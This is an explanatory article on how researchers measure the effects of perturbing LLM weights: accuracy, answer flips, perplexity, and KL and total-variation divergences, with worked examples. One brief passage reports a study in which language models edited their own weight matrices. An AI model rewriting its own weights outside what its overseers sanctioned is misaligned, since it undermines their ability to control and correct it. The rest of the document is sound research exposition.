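# Measuring what changes when the weights of a large language model are perturbed

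## What does it mean to perturb a model's weights, and what could count as an effect?

In a weight perturbation experiment, researchers change some of the numbers stored in a trained neural network, run it again and compare its behaviour with what it was before. Engineers who compress a large language model to fit on cheaper hardware change nearly all of its weights and try to keep any change in behaviour too small to notice. Researchers who want to find out what the parts of a model do change only a few weights, and they hope to see an effect. Both groups have to measure how much the behaviour changed, and the common measures disagree often enough that anyone who says a weight matters also needs to say by which measure.

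Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by assigning a probability to every possible continuation. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the full list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Jurafsky and Martin note that prompting changes only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes for each input, and not the weights. A perturbation is any change that someone makes to the weights after training.

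### Where the weights are

Almost all current large language models are transformers. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a transformer processes a token. The token begins as an identifier in the vocabulary, an embedding matrix turns the identifier into a vector (a list of numbers), and the vector passes through a stack of layers. The stack has from 12 to 96 or more layers, according to the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, and the running total is called the residual stream.

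A layer has two main blocks, attention and feed-forward. In the attention block, three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and converts the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one. It then adds up the values in those proportions, and a fourth matrix, the output matrix, brings the sum back to the width of the residual stream. (Many texts call the proportions "attention weights". They are activations, since the model computes them anew for every input.)

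The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. In the version now common, the gate matrix and the up matrix each map the position's vector to a longer list of numbers. The model passes the gate's list through a smooth non-linear function and multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the down matrix maps the result back to the original width. Each entry of the longer list is a hidden unit, or neuron. *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) counts seven matrices per layer, these three and four in the attention block, in the open models Llama2-7b and Zephyr. Each model has 32 layers, for a total of 224 matrices.

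The matrices are large and vary widely in size. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on an open model with about 30 billion parameters, lists 52 layers, a residual stream 6,656 numbers wide and a feed-forward width of 19,968. One gate matrix therefore has about 133 million weights, and the feed-forward matrices together account for some 20.7 billion of the 25.16 billion weights in the layers. A key matrix has only about 1.7 million. Two experiments that each perturb one matrix can therefore differ almost eightyfold in how many weights they change.

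### From one weight to different text

Suppose a researcher changes a single weight in a gate matrix by δ. Each output of the matrix is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, so one output changes by δ times the input that the weight multiplies. If that input is close to zero, the output barely changes, so the same perturbation may matter for one text and hardly at all for another. If the input is large, the value of one hidden unit changes. The down matrix carries this change into every entry of the residual stream, so every later layer starts from a slightly different vector. Attention in those layers also passes the difference to later positions in the text.

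After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns the next token a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". If a perturbation raises the logit of "the" by 0.2 and leaves the other three unchanged, the probabilities of "all" and "the" become 0.41 and 0.38, so "all" is still the most probable token. If the perturbation raises the logit by 0.4 instead, "the" becomes the most probable, at 0.42 against 0.38. The two tokens are equally probable when the increase is about 0.29, which is the original gap between their log-probabilities. This gap is called the margin, and a slight perturbation can change the most probable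 token at positions where the margin is small.

A changed token affects later predictions, because the model adds each token it produces to the context and predicts the next one from the longer text. For example, a model that writes "all" instead of "the" is likely to write "the" next, and the sentence continues differently. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) divides this process into stages. First the distribution moves, then some token-level decisions change, and then those changes may or may not alter the answer. The effect of a perturbation can die out at any stage, so a measurement at one stage does not show what happens at the next.

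### Greedy decoding, sampling and the seed

Whether a shift in probabilities changes the text also depends on the rule for picking tokens. Columbia University's *COMS 4705* lecture notes define greedy decoding as choosing the most likely token at every step. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives this as the default in its widely used software library, but users can switch to sampling, which draws each token at random according to the probabilities. When sampling, the software divides every logit by a temperature before the softmax. A temperature below one favours the leading tokens, and a temperature above one makes the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 0.7, the example's probabilities of 0.44 and 0.33 become 0.51 and 0.34. Fixing the seed for the random numbers makes a run repeatable, at least in principle.

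With a fixed seed, any difference in sampled text can in a sense be attributed to the perturbation, but the test is extremely sensitive because a small shift in probabilities can change which token is chosen. In the simplest way of sampling, the software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains the random number. In the example, the original model's stretch for "all" runs from 0 to 0.44, so a draw of 0.42 produces "all". After the smaller perturbation, that stretch ends at 0.41, and the same draw produces "the", even though "all" is still the most probable token.

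Hu and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.7, except for their multiple-choice questions, and counted any difference from the unaltered model's output as an effect. They ran one prompt, for a sorting program in Python, under two seeds. In Llama2-7b, the two resulting maps of effective alterations resembled each other more than any other pair of maps did. But one of the regularities they describe, a complementary pattern between rows and columns, was noticeably stronger under one seed than under the other, so some of the detail in such a map depends on the seed.

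A more careful comparison also measures how much the original model's output varies between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) uses a second sample from the unaltered model as its null condition, and cites a definition of "statistically lossless" compression as a change that stays within the original's own run-to-run variation. Greedy decoding removes most of this variation, but it also hides shifts in the probabilities that are too small to change the most likely token.

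### Ways of altering weights, and how many at once

The simplest perturbation is setting a weight to zero. Pruning does this to a subset of a trained model's weights, while quantization rounds the weights to fewer possible values. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (Aizpurua, Singh and Orús, 2026) observes that both often reduce accuracy little or not at all, although other researchers have found individual "super weights" whose removal alone wrecks a model. Hu and colleagues compared zeroing weights with replacing them with the largest or smallest value in their matrix. In most cases, the extreme values changed the output several orders of magnitude more often than zeros did. This is not very surprising, since most weights are already close to zero and zeroing them changes them only slightly. A weight can therefore appear unimportant under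 one perturbation and critical under another.

An experimenter can increase noise gradually, which is partly why Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) preferred it to pruning in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*. They multiplied weights by one plus a random number in LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images as well as text, and had it name pictures. The mildest settings reduced the rate of correct names by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, and the most severe lowered it to between 10% and 25%.

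Rescaling and replacement are less common, but Aizpurua and colleagues tried both on a single gate matrix, in models whose weights they had first reduced to a few dozen shared values per matrix. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a given text better. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing the shared values with random ones in the same rank order raised perplexity from 9.08 to only 9.17, while shuffling the original values among themselves raised it to 20.67. A non-linear rescaling that kept the order but increased the spread of the weights raised it to 1,160. Restoring the original mean and variance after that rescaling brought it back down to 9.09.

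These experiments also show that a perturbation's severity, meaning how much it changes the model's behaviour, can't be judged by how far it moves the weights. In a compressed 3-billion-parameter model with a starting perplexity of 12.32, one random replacement moved the matrix by 3.10 times its original size (measured by root sum of squares) and raised perplexity to 20.98. Shuffling moved the same matrix by only 1.99 times its size but raised perplexity to 460.2.

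The last kind of perturbation is the deliberate edit, designed to produce a particular behaviour. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports sessions in which models edited their own attention and feed-forward matrices and then tested the result. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models mostly added random noise. The 27-billion-parameter model first looked at differences in its activations, then tried to remove a particular direction from its output projections.

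All of these treatments can apply to a single weight, a block of weights, all of a neuron's weights, a matrix or the entire model. The choice usually depends on how much computation the experiment would need. Testing each weight of a Muse Glimmer gate matrix separately would take 133 million altered models. Testing the same matrix in blocks of 64 by 64 weights, the size Hu and colleagues altered, would take 32,448. Yang and colleagues chose a percentage of the hidden units in one layer and perturbed all the weights belonging to them. Perturbing weights in larger groups makes a search feasible, but the experiment then can't show whether one weight in the group produced an effect or hundreds did together.

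### Capability scores and distance measures

A perturbed model can be judged in two broad ways. A capability score compares its output with a standard outside both models, such as an answer key or a text that people wrote. Accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions) is one such score, and perplexity is another. Researchers compute the score before and after the perturbation and report the difference, which is sometimes an improvement. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) describes random perturbations of single components in a model's first layer that raised accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle. The gains came from selecting good copies and letting them vote, and in one of the paper's tests the best single copy gained 11 points on the questions used for selection but only 2.4 on new ones. Because a capability score is a total, it can hide changes in individual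 results that offset each other. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared public question-by-question results for 1,707 pairings of models and tasks, and found that the median share of individual results that changed was about five times the median net change in accuracy.

A distance measure compares the perturbed model with the original, regardless of whether either is right. It may compare their next-token distributions, count the positions where the leading token differs, or count the benchmark answers that switched between right and wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) distinguished distance measures from performance measures in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a study of compressed models. They argued for measuring distance because a compressed model is meant to replace the original, so its users care about any change in behaviour, including changes that cancel out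 in the total score. This is a good argument for compression, but it applies less easily to testing whether a weight supports a skill, because a model's phrasing can change a lot while the skill remains intact.

Some measures that look like distances from the original model describe only the perturbed one. Yang and colleagues computed the divergence of each output distribution from a uniform one, along with other descriptions of its shape. Such a number shows how confident the perturbed model is, but it shows how far the model has moved from its unperturbed state only when compared with the same number for the original.

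Whether an alteration counts as having an effect can depend on which family of measures is used. In Zephyr, Hu and colleagues found columns of the down matrix in layer 30 where alterations badly disrupted the model's descriptive prose on three different prompts, as measured by comparing its word counts with the original model's. Yet no alteration anywhere in that matrix changed any of the model's answers to 21 multiple-choice questions about international law. A researcher using only the quiz would have concluded that altering the matrix had no effect. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed as well as the measures, and 21 questions are very few, but they also found other alterations that lowered the quiz score while leaving one of the descriptions unchanged.

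Felicio found that two pruning methods had opposite effects on Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on the same set of school mathematics problems, even though both moved its predictions equally far from the original model's and changed nearly the same share of its token choices. One method, which simply removes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other, Wanda, raised it by 4.8 points.

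## What does benchmark accuracy show about a perturbation, and what does it hide?

Accuracy is the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly. An evaluator needs a rule for deciding which answer the model gave, and the same perturbation can lower accuracy by many points under one rule and not at all under another.

### From output to a mark

The simplest way to score a multiple-choice test is to give the model each question with lettered options and compare the letter it prints with the answer key. Dutta and colleagues used this method to score MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions from many subjects.

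When the options are phrases or sentences, evaluation software usually compares probabilities instead. It appends each option to the question, multiplies the probabilities the model gives the option's tokens, and counts the option with the highest product as the model's answer. Longer options tend to have lower products because more numbers below one are multiplied, so many evaluators average the log-probability over the tokens, as Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues did in *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026). This correction can change the answer. Suppose the model gives the tokens of a two-token option probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and each token of a four-token option 0.6. The short option has the higher product, 0.20 against 0.13, but the long option has the higher geometric mean per token, 0.60 against 0.45, and therefore the higher average log-probability.

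In free generation, the model writes out its answer. A program then extracts the part to be scored, such as the final number in GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), or runs the code the model wrote against tests.

Comparing option probabilities always yields an answer, even from a model too damaged to write a sentence. Free generation requires the model to stay coherent for many tokens and then give its answer in a form the scoring program can read. It can therefore reveal damage that comparing probabilities misses, but it can also make a change of format look like a loss of knowledge.

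Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, encountered such a format failure with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model. Their MMLU prompt asked for only the letter and gave five examples of this, but the model began to reason instead, and the scoring program often failed to find a letter. When they read the outputs, they found that the model generally knew the answer. The original model behaved the same way, so compression hadn't caused the problem. But across 28 compressed copies, those whose predictions were further from the original's tended to score higher on MMLU and lower on every other benchmark. Someone who looked only at the MMLU scores might conclude that heavier compression had added knowledge. Counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones would avoid this mistake.

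### The guessing floor

A model that picks options at random scores about 25% on four-option questions and 50% on two-option ones. This floor limits how far a perturbation can lower a score. As a rough approximation, suppose a model can answer a share s of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random among k options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/k. With two options, accuracy falls by only five percentage points when s falls by ten. A model that scores 52% on a two-option test can answer just 4% of the questions without guessing, by this estimate, so a perturbation that left it guessing on every question would lower its score by only two points.

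A benchmark can miss severe damage if the model already scored near chance. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, quantized Llama-3.2-3B to several precisions. Between the 8-bit and 2-bit versions, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.23 to 16.95, and accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 62.8% to 54.2%. Accuracy on Winogrande, where the model chooses which of two nouns fits a sentence, fell only from 50.6% to 50.0%, because the 8-bit version was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

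The floor also affects how to read changes in individual answers. Rababah and colleagues report that the original Vicuna-7B and a 6-bit version both scored 52% on Winogrande, but that only 29.4% of the questions were answered correctly by both. Two models that guessed independently, each with a 52% chance of being right, would both be right on 27% of the questions, so the low overlap mainly shows that the answers were already close to guesses. Rababah and colleagues instead interpret it as a case of identical accuracy hiding a change in behaviour.

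### Standard errors and paired comparisons

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, so its accuracy has sampling error. For n questions and an accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points on 1,000 questions and 10 points on 21 questions, the length of the law quiz that Hu and colleagues used.

The original and perturbed models answer the same questions, usually in the same way, so a paired comparison of their scores is more precise than a comparison across separate sets of questions. With separate sets of 1,000 questions, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of about 2 points. In a paired comparison, only answer flips contribute to the difference. If L answers go from right to wrong and G go from wrong to right among n questions, accuracy changes by (G − L)/n, with a standard error of √(L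 + G − (G − L)²/n)/n.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong after a perturbation, and 50 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 1.0 point. The paired standard error is √(110 − 0.1)/1,000, or about 1.05 points, so the fall is smaller than its standard error. McNemar's test, which statisticians often use for this kind of data, treats the 110 changed answers as coin tosses. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 50 would occur more than a third of the time.

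Yet 11% of the answers flipped. The standard error describes how the result might differ on other questions, but if the scoring is repeatable, the perturbed model certainly answered these 110 differently. The result is therefore very strong evidence that the perturbation changed the model's behaviour, but weak evidence that it harmed the model's ability. At this flip rate, a benchmark would need about 4,200 questions for a one-point fall in accuracy to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

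Equal accuracy also only loosely limits the number of flips. Rababah and colleagues point out that two models with 60% accuracy each might both be right on as few as 20% of the questions. In that case, 80% of the answers would have flipped with no change in the score.

### Which questions to ask

The choice of questions can determine whether a researcher detects a perturbation's effect. Suppose a perturbation damages only a model's performance in chemistry, and 10 of a benchmark's 20 chemistry answers go from right to wrong. Over 1,000 questions, accuracy falls by one point, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a hundred unrelated answers changing between right and wrong. Over the 20 chemistry questions, it falls by 50 points, with a paired standard error of about 11.

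This works only if the researcher picks the subset before seeing the results. With enough subjects, some will show a large drop in accuracy by chance. Selecting questions because their answers changed is worse, since it partly guarantees a large effect.

That problem affects one finding in *As easy as PIE*, by Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025). They pruned two older kinds of language model, BERT and a BiLSTM, for text classification, and trained 30 versions of each pruned and unpruned configuration. They then picked out the texts whose majority label differed between the pruned and unpruned versions. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, pruning half of BERT's weights changed the majority label of between 5% and 26% of the texts, depending on the pruning method. Accuracy fell much further on these texts than on the whole test. The paper presents this as hidden damage,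 but selecting texts whose majority label had changed guaranteed that they would account for most of the change in accuracy.

Their comparison of the texts is more informative. The affected texts were generally longer and had more difficult words, so a test of short, easy texts would probably understate the damage. Most of their pruning methods retrained the model during or after pruning, and the others pruned it before training began. The result may therefore not carry over directly to a trained model whose weights are altered without retraining.

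### Flips beside nearly unchanged accuracy

Dutta and colleagues introduced the flip count for compressed language models in 2024. They worked mainly with the chat versions of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Yi (6 and 34 billion), which are now several generations old. They compared each 16-bit original on seven benchmarks with up to six quantized versions, three with 8-bit weights and three with 4-bit weights. In smaller tests they also removed whole layers, pruned weights with Wanda, and deleted rows and columns of matrices with SliceGPT.

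Quantization usually changed accuracy by less than two points, but it flipped up to 13.6% of the answers. The highest figure is for a quantized 7-billion-parameter Llama on MMLU, where accuracy also fell by 2.36 points. On PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical situations, a 4-bit version of the same model scored 77.2%, exactly as the original did, even though 6.09% of the answers had flipped. PIQA has 1,838 questions, so the model lost 56 correct answers and gained 56 others.

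Some alterations cause few flips. 8-bit quantization with GPTQ flipped only 0.3% to 1.4% of MMLU answers, depending on the model. Flips were less common on easier tasks. One 4-bit method flipped 5.7% to 10.9% of answers on MMLU but 3.8% to 6.7% on PIQA. On GSM8K, where the model must write out several steps of reasoning, an 8-bit version of the pretrained Llama2-70b lost only 0.3 points of accuracy, but 14.3% of its answers flipped.

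These counts leave out answers that change from one wrong option to another. Dutta and colleagues excluded them because users may care less about them, and because two models' wrong free-text answers rarely match word for word. Including them would raise the multiple-choice figures by roughly 20% to 40%. Excluding them suits a study of quality, but a researcher who wants to know whether a perturbation changed anything should count them too.

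### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

It seems odd at first that damaging a model corrects almost as many answers as it spoils, because a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer on a four-option test can change to any of three others, only one of which is right. Most models also start with more right answers than wrong ones on these tests.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to the margin, here the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so a perturbation changes them more easily. For Llama2-70b on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

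The original model answered 63.2% of the questions correctly. The perturbed model got 5.0% of those wrong, which lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. It also changed 13.2% of the original's wrong answers, or 4.9% of all answers. About half of these changed answers were correct, which raised accuracy by 2.4 points. That is more than the one in three expected by chance, presumably because the right option was often the runner-up. Accuracy therefore fell by only 0.78 points, although 5.65% of the answers had flipped between right and wrong.

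This explanation also implies that the balance need not always hold. A model that answers almost every question correctly has few wrong answers that could become correct, so losses should outnumber gains. Harsher perturbations can also upset the balance. In the pretrained version of Llama2-7b, one 8-bit method flipped 28.5% of MMLU answers, and accuracy fell by 8 points.

Answers with small margins are also sensitive to changes unrelated to the weights. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested whether disagreement between two quantized copies of a small model could warn a user that an answer was wrong. It found that a better warning sign was whether the answer changed when the options were reordered. A flip may therefore mean only that the model had no firm answer before the perturbation.

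### Perplexity

Perplexity, the other capability score, is computed from a text rather than a set of questions. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and the evaluator records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is exp(−(1/T) Σ log p), where T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. A perturbed model and its original split text into the same tokens, so comparing their perplexities avoids the misleading results that different tokens can cause.

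Perplexity can register a perturbation too slight to change any answer on a test, because probabilities vary continuously. But it is still an average, so changes can cancel out, as they do in accuracy. Suppose the original model gives two successive tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the perturbed model gives them 0.25 and 1.0. One probability has halved and the other has doubled, but their product is still 0.25, so both models have a perplexity of 2.

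Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared Llama2-13b with its quantized versions token by token on a standard Wikipedia text. The changes in log-probability were roughly symmetric around zero. To show how much perplexity can hide, since it is computed from the average log-probability, they added random noise to the log-probabilities of a chat version of the model. Perplexity stayed at 5.70, but the share of tokens where the model's first choice matched the text fell from 61.3% without noise to 58.2% with a noise standard deviation of 1 and 21.5% with a standard deviation of 5.

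The test exaggerates how much perplexity can hide. A model's probabilities must sum to one, and rescaling them after adding so much noise would have raised the perplexity on average. Perplexity stayed constant, which suggests that the calculation skipped this step. Dutta and colleagues offer the noise only as an analogy for compression. Many small changes can offset each other and leave perplexity the same, but if a working model's predictions became this erratic, its perplexity would very probably change.

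### When accuracy is enough

As Dutta and colleagues concede, accuracy may be all that matters to someone whose use closely matches the benchmark. For example, a company that uses a model to write programs cares how many pass their tests, and it loses little if 50 new failures replace 50 old ones.

Nikolić and colleagues state this argument more formally. If V answers flip among N questions and a share f of the flips are gains, the new score is the old score plus V(2f − 1)/N. In the earlier example, V is 110 and f is 50/110, which gives the fall of 1.0 point. The number of flips limits how far the score can move, but the actual change also depends on the split between gains and losses. They compared 17 copies of Qwen3.6 whose predictions were all close to the original's. Copies whose predictions were further from the original's tended to have more flips, but this distance did not correlate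 with their average benchmark score. In programming especially, very different code can do the same job, so a departure from the original isn't necessarily a failure.

The usual reply is that benchmarks rarely match real use that closely. People mostly use chat models to write free text, and a benchmark that checks only the letter of a multiple-choice answer tests little of that.

Dutta and colleagues tested whether models with more flips also write worse. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and had GPT-4 mark the replies out of ten. The original Llama2-70b scored 7.43, and its six quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23, although their MMLU accuracy was within a percentage point of the original's. Among the larger models, those with more flips on MMLU tended to score lower on MT-Bench.

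This is suggestive, but GPT-4's marks are noisy. One quantized version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.35 points higher than its original, and Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains in the smaller models to noise in the marking. Noise of that size could also account for much of the loss in the largest model. The 8-bit GPTQ version of Llama2-70b flipped only 0.26% of MMLU answers but still scored 0.21 points below the original, so noise may have raised the original's score slightly. Dutta and colleagues also read the replies and found the 4-bit version more prone to ramble and ignore instructions. In one case, it didn't begin a story with the sentence given in the prompt. They picked their published examples from about 30 with similar problems and describe this evaluation as subjective.

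### Newer models, and flips that happen anyway

The pattern has persisted in newer models, at least under quantization. Qamar and colleagues tested five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on four benchmarks at six levels of precision. A 4-bit version of Teuken-7B scored 68.7% on PIQA, compared with 68.9% for the original, but 4.84% of its answers flipped. In the 2024 study, a 4-bit version of Llama2-7b had the same accuracy on PIQA as the original, but 4.87% of its answers flipped.

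Nikolić and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models and longer answers. They compared one compressed copy of Qwen3.6 with each of five others on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. In each comparison, between 163 and 190 problems were solved by only one of the two copies. None of these comparisons included the original model, and small differences can grow more over longer answers.

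The flip rates that Rababah and colleagues report need more caution. They give a flip rate of 31.8% for their best case, Mistral-7B on ARC, but this figure also counts every question that both versions got wrong. By the definition used above, their results give a rate of about 15%. Even that may be too high, because the original and quantized models may have been scored differently. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ARC fell from 81.1% to 64.2% at 8 bits, then stayed at about 64.5% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits normally does very little harm, so this pattern suggests a difference in scoring.

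The newer models in these three studies all have 35 billion parameters or fewer. Dutta and colleagues found that larger models usually flipped fewer answers, so flip rates may be lower in the largest current models.

Some answers also flip even when the weights are unchanged. Running the same model in different software, or batching the questions differently, can change how its calculations are rounded and so reverse a near-tie between the two leading tokens. Felicio found that with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, these tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of positions. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland therefore count only the flips beyond those produced by a change of software, a restart or a different batch. The earlier flip counts would be easier to interpret with such a baseline. It matters most in experiments on single weights, where the perturbation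 may flip only a handful of answers and an unaltered model might flip as many when rerun under slightly different conditions.

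## How is the change in a model's output measured directly?

The simplest distance measures need only the text that each model writes. Finer ones need the probabilities from which the software picks each token.

### Comparing the texts

The crudest measure is exact match, which checks whether two texts are identical character for character. Hu and colleagues borrow a term from genetics and call an alteration "silent" if the output passes this check. Most of their non-silent alterations had very weak effects, such as one changed answer in the 21-question quiz. Exact match can't distinguish weak effects from strong ones, because it counts both a moved comma and a page of gibberish as a difference.

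Hu and colleagues graded the severity of a change in descriptive prose by comparing word counts. If a word w occurs c(w) times in one text and d(w) times in the other, the bag-of-words cosine similarity is Σ c(w)d(w) / (√Σ c(w)² × √Σ d(w)²). It is 1 when the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common. They treated a similarity below 0.5 as a severe disruption.

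Word counts don't capture order or meaning. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) gives the example of two medical recommendations, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". The two sentences mean the same thing, but they share only three of their five words, so their similarity is 0.60. Inserting "not" before "suggested" in the first sentence reverses the advice, yet the new sentence has a similarity of 0.91 to the original.

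Embedding similarity is meant to compare the meanings of two texts. A separate neural network, the embedding model, turns each text y into a vector e(y), and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, e(y)·e(y′) / (‖e(y)‖ ‖e(y′)‖). This still needs only the text, but the result depends on what the embedding model captures. The score also doesn't show how the text changed. Some of Hu and colleagues' alterations made Zephyr answer a request about the life cycle of fruit flies in verse or as a dialogue, and a similarity score can't distinguish such an answer from a broken one that is equally far from the original.

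### Teacher forcing

When the original and perturbed models generate text freely, one changed token can change all the later ones, and an extra word in one output shifts the position of every later token even if the rest of the text is identical. Suppose a perturbation changes the most probable token at 1% of positions, independently of one another. A 200-token greedy answer would have a 13% chance of staying identical, and a 1,000-token answer would have almost none. The result of an exact-match test of this perturbation would therefore depend largely on the length of the answers.

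Teacher forcing avoids this problem. The researcher gives both models the same fixed text. At each position t, the original model computes a next-token distribution p_t and the perturbed model computes q_t, both from the same preceding tokens. Even if the two models' most likely tokens differ at one position, both models continue from the token in the fixed text, so an early difference doesn't change the input at later positions.

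Felicio mostly used the original model's greedy answers as the fixed text. One test set used Wikipedia text instead, because base models (those without chat training) tend to repeat themselves under greedy decoding. When the fixed text is the original's greedy answer, the perturbed model would write the same answer if and only if its leading token matches the original's at every position, ignoring rounding differences.

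Teacher forcing feeds the perturbed model the original model's tokens at every step, so it can't show whether the perturbed model would recover from a changed token or begin to ramble on its own. A researcher who wants to know how a perturbation affects writing still needs to let the model continue from its own tokens.

### Comparing the predictions

The token flip rate is the share of positions at which the original and perturbed models have different most probable tokens. Computing it requires only those tokens. It doesn't measure probability shifts that leave the most probable token unchanged, and it counts a flip between two nearly tied tokens the same as a flip away from a confident prediction.

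Total variation compares the two models' whole distributions, p and q, at one position. It equals ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, where v runs over the vocabulary, and ranges from 0 to 1. This is the amount of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. It is also the chance that the two models sample different tokens when their random draws are matched to make them agree as often as possible.

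KL divergence is Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities of token v under the original and perturbed models. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. Because p(v) weights each term, KL rises steeply, with no upper limit, when a token that was likely under the original becomes almost impossible under the perturbed model. Exchanging p and q usually gives a different number, so a report should specify the direction. Felicio weights by the original's probabilities because the question is how the perturbation disturbs the original's predictions.

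Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences of the two models' output distributions, p and q, from their mean, m = ½(p + q). Swapping the models doesn't change its value, which can't exceed log 2, or about 0.693 nats.

These three measures in principle need the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but a short list may be enough. Felicio kept the 64 tokens most likely under the original model and combined the rest. Using the full vocabulary would have raised KL by a median of 0.3% and total variation by 0.1%.

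Researchers usually average each measure over all positions, which can hide whether a perturbation changed many predictions slightly or a few drastically. None of these measures accounts for meaning, so moving 0.12 of probability from "sofa" to "couch" counts the same as moving it from "yes" to "no".

### A worked example

Suppose the only possible next tokens are "red", "blue" and "green", and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Perturbation A changes these to 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20. Perturbation B changes them to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

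| | Original | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading token | red | blue | red |
| Total variation from the original | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.036 | 0.092 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| Answer if "red" is correct | right | wrong | right |
| Perplexity if "red" is correct | 2.00 | 2.63 | 1.43 |
| Answer if "blue" is correct | wrong | right | wrong |
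| Perplexity if "blue" is correct | 3.33 | 2.38 | 5.00 |

For perturbation A, total variation is half of (0.12 + 0.12), and KL is 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.38) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.42), or 0.137 − 0.101. "Green" adds nothing to either, since its probability hasn't changed.

Perturbation B is further from the original by all three divergences, but it does not change the greedy output. The original gives "red" 0.20 more probability than "blue", so moving just over 0.10 from "red" to "blue" makes "blue" the most likely token. Perturbation A does this. Perturbation B moves more probability, but adds it to "red", which was already the most likely token.

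If "red" is correct, perturbation A lowers accuracy, while perturbation B leaves accuracy unchanged and improves perplexity. If "blue" is correct, perturbation A improves both scores, and perturbation B worsens only perplexity. The distances are the same in both cases because they don't depend on which token is correct.

KL is nevertheless closely related to perplexity, because it equals the average rise in log-perplexity on text sampled from the original model. Under perturbation A, log-perplexity rises by 0.274 if the next token is "red", falls by 0.336 if it is "blue" and stays the same if it is "green". The average of these changes, weighted by the original model's probabilities, is 0.036, which is the KL divergence. On text that people wrote, the change in log-perplexity can be larger than the KL divergence, smaller or even negative.

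### How much does the output vary without a perturbation?

The variation between runs of the unaltered model sets a noise floor for any distance measure. When the models sample their text, most of the variation comes from the random draws. Teacher forcing removes this source because the software computes the probabilities without sampling from them, but rounding differences remain.

Graphics processors (GPUs) add long lists of numbers in parallel, and because each sum is rounded, the total depends on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If either is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and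 adding the other still leaves the total at 1.

The order can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of inputs the software processes together). Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters under twelve combinations of these settings, with greedy decoding and unchanged weights. One was a small DeepSeek reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of its responses diverged at some point between the runs, compared with only 2.2% when the model used 32-bit arithmetic.

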